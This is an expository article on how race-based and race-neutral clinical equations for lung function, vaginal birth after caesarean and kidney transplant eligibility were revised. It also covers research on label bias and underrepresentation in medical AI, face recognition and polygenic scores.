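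Projections from a national health survey suggest that race-neutral equations would change whether about 12.5 million Americans count as having a lung impairment. Findings of impairment without obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. About 754,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, while 1.27 million White adults would newly pass it. These figures overstate the practical effect because many of the people counted would never apply for the job. Disability payments to Black veterans would rise by about $1.1 billion a year, and those to White veterans would fall by about $0.5 billion.

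### Whether the new categories match disease

If separate norms removed only harmless differences, they should identify ill people better than a single norm does. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* tested this on current and former smokers, using equations built from healthy people who had never smoked. The race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans. In several large American and British datasets, the 2012 and race-neutral equations ranked people's risk of symptoms, new lung disease and death almost equally well, with AUCs that differed by about 0.01 at most.

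This is evidence against the idea that the racial difference in lung volume is harmless, but it is not conclusive. Poverty can shorten lives through causes unrelated to the lungs, so a norm that ranks poorer groups as sicker may predict death well for the wrong reason. Chest scans are less open to this objection. An AUC also averages over every possible limit, but a doctor uses only one. For most of the outcomes studied, the race-neutral equations at the usual limit flagged more of the Black patients who went on to have the outcome, but also more of those who did not.

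*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at a single centre over time. FEV1 followed a similar course in Black patients whom the race-neutral equation reclassified from normal to abnormal and in Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal under both. These findings support the new categories more directly than a count of changed results.

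### Age, ancestry and children in The Gambia

Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, found a technical fault in the race-neutral equations, which they date to 2023, when the GLI published them. The GLI gave each group one weight for all ages, but the groups' shares of the sample varied with age. Caucasians, who had the largest predicted volumes, were most over-represented among young children and older adults. The fitted curve therefore mixed the effect of age with the effect of group.

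In adults this makes lung volume appear to decline too slowly. For women over 78 and men over 91 of average height, the race-neutral equation predicts a larger FVC than any of the four separate norms, which no average of those norms could do. In children the error is in the opposite direction, as the race-neutral prediction roughly matches the Caucasian norm in early childhood but is about 8% below it by age 19. At the oldest ages the data were so sparse that a single North East Asian man, whose measurement was weighted more than 18 times as heavily as a Caucasian man's, produced a spike in his group's contribution.

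Better sampling would help here, either by recruiting more people at the ages where some groups are scarce or by using weights that vary with age. Graham and colleagues recommend a simpler alternative, the GLI's 2012 category "Other", which averages the four groups' norms and so keeps their shared pattern of ageing. Using it would repair the curve but would still define normal lung function as an equal average of the four groups. Moffett's team found that "Other" changed more patients' results than the race-neutral equation did, so adopting it would not return most people to their old categories.

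The race-neutral norm fitted a sample of healthy Gambian children worse than the African American norm did. *Impact of race-neutral global reference equations on spirometry interpretation in healthy children* (Nkereuwem, Edem and colleagues, 2024) analysed usable tests from 86 children aged 5 to 18 with no known chronic lung disease. If a norm fits such children well, their average should be close to its expected value. Their average FVC was 0.97 standard deviations below the expected value on the African American norm and 1.66 below it on the race-neutral norm. The African American norm classified 27% of the children as abnormal, and the race-neutral norm about half.

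The researchers call for equations specific to the region or entirely new ones. They also name nutrition, environmental exposures and poverty as likely influences on lung function, and a third of the children lived with tobacco smoke. A new equation based on a representative sample of Gambian children would fit them very well, but it would count any harm that most of them share as normal. If the present equations were kept, many families would be told that a child with no symptoms has abnormal lungs. The study is small, but testing more children in the same way would not settle which equations to use.

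Some specialists argue that ancestry helps predict lung size. Graham's team holds that the relation between height and lung volume differs by ancestry, so doctors using a single norm will overdiagnose some people and underdiagnose others until they have better measures of body structure. Quanjer and colleagues cite work in which predictions for people who call themselves African American could be off by up to 200 ml when researchers lacked genetic data. That finding supports using ancestry but counts against using race, since it shows how much people within one racial category differ. Boas and colleagues accept that genetic ancestry contributes but deny that race can substitute for it. Even a precise genetic measure would not fully solve the problem, because ancestry can be associated with where people live and what they breathe.

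In *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), the American Thoracic Society recommends the race-neutral equations but cautions that the effects of the change are uncertain and could include harm. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), who helped to develop the equations, defend them in *Author Reply* and cite nine publications in support. But they write that every reference equation rests on "an outdated concept of health" that ignores many influences on the lungs over a lifetime.

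### Normal lungs and the ability to work

The right comparison depends on the decision. If a doctor wants to know whether a patient has lost lung function, the patient's own earlier results would be a better standard than any group's average, although few people have them. If the question is whether someone can do a physically demanding job, the job's demands matter more than what is typical of other people.

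Khazanchi and colleagues show how American disability programmes came to confuse these questions. In the mid-twentieth century, the Social Security Administration considered exercise tests the best measure of a person's remaining capacity to work. It could not run thousands of these tests, so it estimated maximum oxygen use during exercise from breathing tests at rest. Early studies found that the estimates could differ from measured oxygen use by up to 150%. The American Medical Association later graded impairment by percent predicted in its guides, without evidence that the grades corresponded to what people could do, and in 1984 it added a fixed adjustment for Black patients.

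The 1974 asbestos study contained evidence against that adjustment. It found no racial difference in the breathing capacity that men needed to reach a given level of oxygen use during exercise. A Black worker and a White worker with the same FEV1 could therefore be expected to have the same capacity for exertion, even if one result was typical of his group and the other was low. The study had only 244 participants, all men, but its result suggests that adjusting for race introduces an error when judging fitness to work, even if the racial difference in lung size is entirely innate.

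In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning used race-specific standards to argue that Black workers in Baltimore were not impaired enough to join a lawsuit over asbestos. A judge rejected the argument in 1999. In 2024 the editors of the association's guides agreed to recommend the race-neutral equations, but Khazanchi's team reported in July 2025 that several federal programmes still required race-based ones. The team considers the new equations an improvement, but says spirometry is still only weakly linked to disability.

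*Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that an international panel of 27 experts has agreed on ten factors that should be recorded for each patient when assessing lung function with spirometry. Records of exposures could help researchers distinguish harm from harmless variation in lung function, which collecting more measurements of lung volume cannot do.

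### What the birth calculator learned

A woman who has had one caesarean must usually choose between attempting labour in her next pregnancy and scheduling another caesarean. *Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model* notes that American and British professional bodies consider most women with one standard caesarean scar good candidates for labour, if the hospital has the staff and equipment for an emergency. Labour avoids surgery if it succeeds, but a failed attempt ends in an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one.

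In 2007 William Grobman and colleagues published a calculator to inform this choice. They fitted it to records from American academic hospitals, and its label was whether an attempt at labour ended in a vaginal birth. It estimates the logarithm of the odds of success as

3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × body-mass index − 0.671 if Black − 0.680 if Hispanic + 0.888 if any earlier vaginal birth + 1.003 if a vaginal birth since the caesarean − 0.632 if the reason for the caesarean may recur

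For a 30-year-old woman with a body-mass index of 25, no vaginal births and a first caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the calculator estimates a 75% chance of a successful vaginal birth if she is White and 60% if she is Black or Hispanic. Recording her as Black lowers the estimate by the same amount as adding 11 points to her body-mass index.

The hospitals had recorded the births correctly, and Black and Hispanic women in the data did have fewer successful attempts. But whether labour ends in a vaginal birth depends partly on decisions by the people managing it, such as how long they wait before recommending surgery. If they recommended surgery sooner for some women, the resulting caesareans were labelled as failed attempts. Similarly, the accurate death records in the pneumonia data reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had received.

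Vyas and colleagues noted that marital status and type of insurance also predicted successful vaginal birth in the original research, but the developers left them out of the calculator. Few doctors would conclude that a woman's body is less suited to labour because she is unmarried. A term for race is easily read as a biological difference, although it may reflect the same social conditions as marital status and insurance.

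### The 2021 revision

In 2021, Grobman and colleagues used the same registry of births to publish a calculator without race and ethnicity. The analysis covered 11,687 women who had attempted labour at term, 74% of whom gave birth vaginally. The new version keeps age, earlier vaginal births and the reason for the first caesarean. It replaces body-mass index with separate height and weight, and adds treatment for chronic high blood pressure. Its AUC was about 0.75, the same as the earlier calculator's, so it ranked women by their chance of vaginal birth about as well without race.

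An equal AUC does not show that the predictions are accurate within each group. If Black and Hispanic women in the registry still had a lower success rate than other women with the same inputs, the new calculator overestimates their chances under the care recorded in the registry and underestimates everyone else's. If unequal treatment caused the gap, the higher estimate may be closer to what these women could expect from a hospital that treats them well. If unmeasured health problems caused it, the higher estimate may lead some women to attempt a labour that is likely to fail. The revision changed the calculator's inputs but not its label, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

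Tests in other countries show how much results can depend on the setting. *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery in Chinese parturients* applied the original calculator to 444 women in Nanjing, 83.3% of whom gave birth vaginally, and found an AUC of 0.831. Adding the mother's height and the baby's estimated weight raised the AUC to 0.857, but the difference could be due to chance.

At a Colombian hospital, the same calculator greatly overestimated women's chances of a vaginal birth. *Validation of a predictive model for successful vaginal birth after cesarean section* reports that among 259 women with a predicted chance above 90%, only 64% had a vaginal birth. Among the 77 women with a predicted chance between 61% and 90%, only five did. Differences between the women could account for some of this, but such low figures suggest that the hospital turned to surgery much more readily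 than the hospitals that supplied the calculator's original data. Refitting the calculator to Colombian births would correct its forecasts for that hospital. But doctors using it would then tell women with a good chance of a vaginal birth elsewhere that they had almost none, which would be true only as long as the hospital kept its present practice.

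## Experiments that vary the sample and the label separately

Researchers who study a revised clinical algorithm cannot control its faults, but in an experiment they can create faults deliberately. They remove people from a dataset or corrupt labels by a chosen amount, train a model on the result, and test it on unaltered data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and four colleagues did this with seven datasets and found that wrong labels for a group usually did much more harm than leaving the group out. However, research on skin disease, face recognition and genetics has found large errors for groups that are scarce in the training data. These findings can both be right because the harm from leaving a group out depends on whether its labels are correct and whether the inputs mean the same thing for that group as for others.

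### Removing people and flipping labels

Two of the seven datasets contain medical images, one of chest X-rays and one of skin conditions. The others cover income, employment, credit, reoffending and local crime rates. Ceccon's team divided each dataset into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They divided the income data twice, once by gender and once by marital status, which made eight settings.

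In the first experiment, the researchers removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In the second, they kept everyone but changed the same percentages of the group's positive labels to negative, so that a woman with a lung disease, for example, was labeled healthy. They never gave the models group membership as an input, and they trained each model ten times.

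Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates. A model's true positive rate is the share of people labeled positive in the test data whom the model also marks as positive. If a model detects 60% of the abnormal X-rays among men and 50% among women, the gap is 0.10. The table gives the average gap for logistic regression in the first six settings and for neural networks in the two with images.

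| What the model predicts, and the disadvantaged group | Data unchanged | Group absent | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low local crime, non-White communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
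| Employment, non-White people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Tumours in skin images, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

A network trained only on men's X-rays detected 39% of the abnormalities in women, compared with 44% for a network trained on both sexes. When the researchers changed all of the women's positive labels to negative, the network trained on both sexes detected 3%. It still did well on men, because a classifier can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), so the network could learn to label women healthy without doing the same to men.

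In the reoffending data, the inputs reveal less about the group. Flipping all the labels for Black defendants seems to have narrowed the gap slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, but the model became useless for everyone. Its true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for White defendants, whose labels were unchanged.

Leaving women out of the training data did matter for predictions of income. With a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, the gap rose from 0.10 to 0.30 when women were left out, but only to 0.20 when a fifth of their positive labels were wrong. The census data include each person's position in the household, such as husband or wife, and a model trained only on men has no examples of wives. That may explain the result, although the researchers did not test it. When they removed 80% of the women instead of all of them, the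 gap was only 0.12.

### When leaving a group out does less harm

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two faults. They flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then compared training on the group with these labels to leaving the group out. Leaving it out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight settings, but the difference was often tiny. It exceeded its standard deviation only for the income of unmarried people, where leaving them out reduced the gap by 0.13.

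The two exceptions, reoffending and chest X-rays, are doubtful. If a group is absent, its labels cannot affect the model, so the separate experiments should produce about the same result as the joint one. But the X-ray gap was 0.06 without women and 0.09 with 20% of their labels flipped, so leaving women out was better by 0.03. In the joint test, including them was better by 0.03. The reoffending results are inconsistent in the same way. Differences this small are a poor basis for deciding whom to include.

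A short calculation shows why leaving a group out can be the better choice. For people with inputs *x*, let *m*_A(*x*) be the chance of a positive outcome in group A and *m*_D(*x*) the chance in group D. With enough data, a flexible model trained only on group A predicts *m*_A(*x*) for everyone, so its error for group D is

*m*_A(*x*) − *m*_D(*x*)

Now suppose that the developers include group D, but a share *f* of its positive labels are wrong, and the inputs reveal who belongs to it. The model then predicts (1 − *f*)*m*_D(*x*) for the group, an error of

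−*f* × *m*_D(*x*)

Training without group D is more accurate when the two groups' true chances at the same inputs differ by less than *f* × *m*_D(*x*). For a person in group D with a true chance of 60%, flipping a fifth of the positive labels lowers the prediction to 48%. If the model marks people as positive above 50%, it misses this person. A model trained without group D makes a smaller error if the chance in group A at the same inputs is between 48% and 72%.

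If the two groups are alike at the same inputs, leaving one out does no harm beyond shrinking the sample, which fits the employment results. The omission does serious harm when the groups differ a lot and the labels are right.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two percentage scales in these experiments are not comparable. Removing 20% of a group leaves the other 80% with correct labels, so the chance error in estimates for that group rises by only about 12%. Flipping 20% of the positive labels changes what the model converges to. Flipping all of them trains the model on data in which nobody in the group is ever ill, which no real set of hospital records would show. So the experiments cannot show that label bias is eight times as harmful as underrepresentation, even though 0.48 is eight times 0.06.

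The flips are also artificial because Ceccon's team chose them at random among one group's positive cases. Real missed diagnoses occur in every group and are probably more common among people with mild disease or little access to a doctor. Random flips leave the ranking within the group unchanged, but errors that depend on the inputs can reverse it, as with the missed diabetes diagnoses described earlier. Real label bias could therefore be more harmful than the same number of random flips.

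The measure has a weakness too, because it ignores false alarms. In the income data, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people had high incomes. A model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often, so it finds more of the unmarried people who have them. This narrows the gap, which does not count the unmarried people whom the model wrongly predicts to have high incomes.

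A deeper problem is that the experiments treat the original labels as true. The researchers call their test data "unbiased" but explain that they mean only that it is a random sample of the original dataset. The reoffending label depends on whom the police arrested, and the chest X-ray labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that audits have found label errors in widely used chest X-ray datasets. If radiologists already missed more disease in women, the gap of 0.01 measured in the unchanged data would understate the true gap, and the error could not be detected from these labels.

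Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasizes underrepresentation in training data, but they urge readers not to neglect inclusion because of this. Since good data about disadvantaged groups are scarce, they recommend using them first to test models. This is sensible because a developer who leaves a group out of the training data still needs correctly labelled cases from it to find out whether the model works for that group.

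### Label errors made by real software

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used label errors that had arisen in practice. They trained models to outline tumours in breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients. Each scan had two outlines, one drawn by expert radiologists and one produced by existing software. The software's outlines were less accurate for younger patients. Their overlap with the experts' outlines, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.8 only about 70% as often in patients aged 40 or under as in those aged 55 or over.

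The team trained one model on the experts' outlines and another on the software's, each with 349 patients from each of three age groups, and tested both against the experts' outlines. The model trained on the experts' labels had an average overlap of 0.730 for the youngest group and 0.770 for the oldest, a gap of 0.040. The model trained on the software's labels averaged 0.680 and 0.746, a gap of 0.066. The worse labels therefore reduced accuracy in both groups, but about twice as much in the youngest group, even though the sample was balanced by age.

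This is better evidence that realistic label errors can widen an accuracy gap than random label flips provide, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy varied widely between patients, and the researchers tested whether each model's accuracy differed by age, but not whether one model's age gap was significantly larger than the other's.

Giving every age group the same numbers of easy and hard cases did not help much either, leaving a gap of 0.036. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the tumours, which were 66% larger on average in the youngest group and varied more. A group with more varied tumours may need more examples to reach the same accuracy, but each group in the experiments had the same number.

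Parikh's team also tested the model trained on expert labels against the software's outlines. The gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040, so the faulty outlines exaggerated the disparity. Faulty test labels can also conceal a disparity, as happened in care management when predictions were compared with recorded costs.

### Skin disease on dark skin

Skin disease provides some of the strongest evidence that representation matters, because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied, so they knew from the tissue whether each lesion was malignant. They matched lesions on dark skin with lesions on light skin that had the same or a similar diagnosis.

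All three existing models tested did worse on dark skin than on light skin. DeepDerm had an AUC of 0.61 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, which is no better than chance. It detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Another model, trained on the HAM10000 dataset, had an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.57 on dark skin.

The team then fine-tuned these two models, continuing their training on the diverse photographs. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the other model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77, closing the gap in both. Training methods designed to make models fairer had not reduced DeepDerm's gap without the new images. Performance on light skin improved too, so some of the improvement probably came from learning about rarer diseases or the clinics' style of photography, but performance on dark skin improved much more.

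The diverse sample helped because the biopsies provided correct labels. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs by eye, as dermatologists often do to label training data, and their majority vote identified 72% of the cancers on light skin but only 59% on dark skin. If the researchers had used these judgements as labels, they would have trained the models to call 41% of the cancers on dark skin benign. A diverse sample helped for the same reason when researchers trained a network on X-rays labelled with patients' own reports of knee pain.

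Ceccon's team found a much smaller effect in its skin images, where removing images of dark skin raised the gap only from 0.09 to 0.11. But the team removed only the two darkest of six skin types, so the model still learned from medium skin tones. The images also came from online atlases, whose labels Daneshjou and colleagues consider unreliable because no biopsies confirm the cancers. The difference between the two studies is therefore weak evidence that representation is unimportant in dermatology.

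Training on equal numbers of images from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained separate models on equal numbers of images of light and darker skin to distinguish two skin cancers. The model for darker skin did worse, perhaps because the diseases vary more in appearance or stand out less on darker skin. Aggarwal concludes that developers would need more images of darker skin than of light skin, but the image sets were small.

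### Coverage of diseases as well as skin tones

Recent studies suggest that diseases missing from the training data can be a bigger problem than missing skin tones. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its top three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Its errors were associated with certain types of disease but not with age, sex or skin type. After the researchers added training data for rarer conditions, the figures rose to 85% and 83%.

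The finding about skin type is less secure than the one about diseases. Only 63 patients, fewer than 5% of those whose skin type was known, had one of the two darkest types. Also, the diagnoses treated as correct were the opinions of a panel of dermatologists who had looked at the photographs, so the test could not reveal mistakes that the model shared with the panel.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They took a model trained to recognize skin cancers and related growths, kept its image processing fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. Its balanced accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly in each category, averaged across categories, was 0.62 on familiar diseases. It was 0.21 on a dataset dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections, and random guessing among the seven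 categories would have given 0.14. A model first trained on a broader range of skin diseases reached 0.36.

In the biopsied Stanford images, accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups, depending on the model. The lightest group did worst with one model and the darkest with another. But each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone will usually produce some gap between the best and worst of three groups. The comparison with disease is also rough, because the skin-tone test had two categories and the disease test had seven.

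Other evidence suggests that the skin-tone gap persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, estimates that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test on 324 biopsy-confirmed images in which ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination with magnifying instruments, notes that the literature rarely allows researchers to separate the effect of pigmentation from those of lesion mix, imaging method or patient selection.

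These studies mean that adding photographs of dark skin is not enough if they all show cancers and the clinic mostly treats eczema. Missing diseases are still a sampling fault, and Kunwor's results suggest that correcting it may take few labelled examples. With ten per category, the classifier built on the broader model reached 0.41, slightly better than with the full training set. The classifier built on the cancer model reached only 0.19.

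### Face recognition

Face recognition has an unusually clear label, which is whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of different people. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that algorithms developed in the United States had high rates of false positives for Asian, African American and Native American faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have as large a difference in false positives between Asian and White faces.

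The natural explanation is that developers in Asia trained their software on more Asian faces. NIST called the result an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, but it had not studied causes, and the algorithms may have differed in other ways. This evidence is therefore weaker than that from Daneshjou's experiment, in which the same models improved after further training on diverse images.

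The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* points out that in the 2019 study, the most accurate algorithms for identifying a person had "undetectable" differences in false positives between groups. But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that software that checks whether two photographs match still showed differences between groups in NIST's results that September.

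Training data cannot account for every error. In face recognition, a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks demographic differences in face recognition errors, explains that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. If cameras take worse pictures of some people, better photography would help more than a larger training set.

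Better data also cannot prevent people from misusing a face recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

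### Genetic scores across ancestries

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects from large samples of people, mostly of European ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders* reports that scores developed in Europeans are 1.6 to 4.5 times less accurate in people of other ancestries.

One reason is that many variants in a score are only markers, which people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that affects the trait. How often the two occur together varies with ancestry, so the same marker can be informative in one population and nearly useless in another. In the notation above, *m*_A(*x*) and *m*_D(*x*) differ, even if researchers measure the trait perfectly in both groups.

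*Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (Smit et al., 2025) describes a score for body-mass index developed with data on up to 5.1 million people, 71.1% of European ancestry and 4.6% of African ancestry. The score explained 17.6% of the variation in body-mass index among Europeans in a large British dataset, 5.1% and 6.3% in two samples of African Americans, and 2.2% in rural Uganda.

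The researchers also compared scores based on a single ancestry with a score that combined data from all five ancestry groups and weighted them differently for each population. For people of African ancestry in the British data, the combined score explained 7.2% of the variation, 2.6 times as much as the score based only on people of African ancestry. A large sample can therefore improve a score even when most of the sample comes from other populations, as long as the model allows effects to differ between populations.

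Sample size alone does not explain the remaining differences. The researchers had data on up to 239,000 people of African ancestry and only 75,000 of South Asian ancestry, yet the combined score explained more than 12% of the variation among Central and South Asian people in Britain. The relation between markers and weight is probably closer to the European pattern in South Asians than in people of African ancestry.

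In *Variability of polygenic prediction for body mass index in Africa*, Chikowore, Läll and Micklesfield also found that a score based on several ancestries did better than a European one. They credit the diverse data with more precisely locating the variants that affect weight. A mixed sample can therefore improve genetic markers in a way it could not improve creatinine, because researchers can measure many neighbouring variants and learn which ones matter. But the score's accuracy varied between eastern, southern and western Africa, depending on exercise, smoking, alcohol and social conditions. Adding more African genomes would not capture those influences unless researchers also recorded them.

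Scores for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, show a similar pattern. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* describes scores developed with diverse participants and data on related traits. In relative terms, they explained 71% more of the variation in risk among South Asian people and 56% more among people of African ancestry. But the AUC was only 0.57 for African ancestry, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for European and East Asian ancestry. Underdiagnosis could account for part of this gap, because doctors need a recording of the heart's rhythm to detect the condition.

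Body-mass index is less prone to that problem because researchers can weigh and measure everyone the same way, but it is still a proxy for excess fat. Among Europeans in the British data, Smit and colleagues found that their score separated people better by body-mass index than by body-fat percentage or waist-to-hip ratio.

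## What happened to patients after the revisions

A new equation affects patients only if it changes a decision about their care. In kidney medicine, removing race from the equation led to a national policy on transplant waiting lists, and researchers have counted the transplants that followed. The effects of the new lung equations are harder to observe, and most estimates come from recalculating old test results.

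### How candidates gain and regain waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), administered by the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. A candidate's priority for a kidney from a deceased donor depends largely on waiting time. Candidates qualify for waiting time if they need regular dialysis or have an eGFR of 20 or less (Li 2024, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). If they qualify by a blood test taken before they joined the list, their waiting time still starts on the day they joined.

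With the old race factor, a Black patient's reported eGFR reached 20 only when the estimate without the factor had fallen to about 17.3. If kidney function declines by 3 ml/min a year, the factor delayed reaching 20 by 11 months. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* describes a study that used patients' actual rates of decline and found a median delay of half a year.

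OPTN banned equations with a race term on 27 July 2022, but the ban did not help candidates who had already lost waiting time. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* proposed a way to restore that time, but let each transplant programme choose whether to take part. The final policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023, required every kidney programme to review its whole list within a year and apply for credit for each eligible candidate.

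According to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), a candidate must be recorded as Black on the waiting list to be eligible, and the transplant programme must find a past test whose eGFR was above 20 with the race factor but would have been 20 or less without it. SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, states that the candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

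This rule can restore more time than the race factor took away. Suppose a Black patient's eGFR fell to 20 in 2015 without the factor and in 2016 with it, and the patient joined the list in 2018. The factor delayed eligibility by one year, but the credit is three years. A White patient with the same dates would get no credit for the years before joining. This may partly explain why the median credit was 1.7 years when the estimated delay was half a year. But a high estimate may have led doctors to refer the patient later, in which case some of the extra credit makes up for waiting time the patient did lose.

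### Transplants after January 2023

A team led by Rohan Khazanchi published an evaluation of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 56,344 of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit. The middle half gained 0.9 to 3.0 years, and the largest credit was 21.2 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these candidates received a kidney during the study, but that many would have received one anyway.

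The team used an interrupted time series to estimate how many transplants the policy added. This method fits a trend to the transplant rate before a policy starts, then tests whether the rate jumps at that point and whether the trend changes afterwards. It is quasi-experimental because nobody assigned the policy at random, so the estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the policy.

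The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for all other candidates did not change significantly. Among Black candidates, deceased-donor transplants increased, but living-donor transplants, which do not depend on waiting time, did not change significantly. This pattern makes it more likely that the credits caused the increase.

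The estimate still depends on a short baseline. The data start in January 2022, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, so the team had one year from which to project the trend. The ban on race-based equations came in the middle of that year. Programmes also submitted their applications over the following year, so the true effect probably built up gradually.

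The study also cannot show whether the race factor's error came from a faulty target or a faulty sample. The programmes reinterpreted old blood tests under a new rule, and no group of candidates received credit based on an equation refitted to a broader sample. The result measures what happens when a health system stops using a race factor and compensates people for its past use.

### Whether other candidates lost, and whether the gain lasted

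Credits change the order of the waiting list without adding any kidneys. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that better care for Black candidates had not harmed people of other races, but the data support a weaker conclusion. The study had 2.2 candidates of other races for each Black candidate, so if every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for them, their transplant rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so complete displacement is unlikely, but some is possible. Transplants were also becoming more common overall, which could have hidden a loss. Any loss would have fallen partly on Black candidates without credit, who also moved down the list.

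After the initial jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says the rate flattened because the policy corrected a past wrong and that correction is now complete. A one-off gain is plausible, because the number of people waiting with restored time shrinks as they receive kidneys. But the rate for other candidates fell by the same amount each month, so the decline does not show that Black candidates lost their gain relative to everyone else. At that pace, the initial increase would take more than four years to disappear.

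OPTN's monitoring shows why a comparison group matters. Li compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. The share of kidney transplants that went to Black recipients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and the share of Black recipients who received a transplant before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. White recipients' share of transplants fell from 42.6% to 40.0%, although their number rose from 20,998 to 21,843. The table gives two further outcomes. Its transplant figures cover only deceased donors and compare candidates who joined the waiting list in the year before the ban with those who joined in the year after.

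| Candidates | Transplant within a year, before | Transplant within a year, after | Deaths per 100 patient-years, before | Deaths per 100 patient-years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.14 | 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.35 | 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.01 | 4.47 |

Asian candidates' chance of a transplant rose as much as Black candidates' did, although Asian candidates could not receive credit. Deaths fell in every group, and Li cautions that the policy may not explain the drop among Black candidates. The earlier period also included the first years of the Covid-19 pandemic.

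### Candidates without old test results

Most Black candidates received no credit. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports a study by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado, who found that programmes had modified 32% of Black candidates' listings in the policy's first year. Khazanchi also told the Associated Press that fewer than one in three had received credit, but his study's totals give 37%, so the two figures probably reflect different ways of counting candidates.

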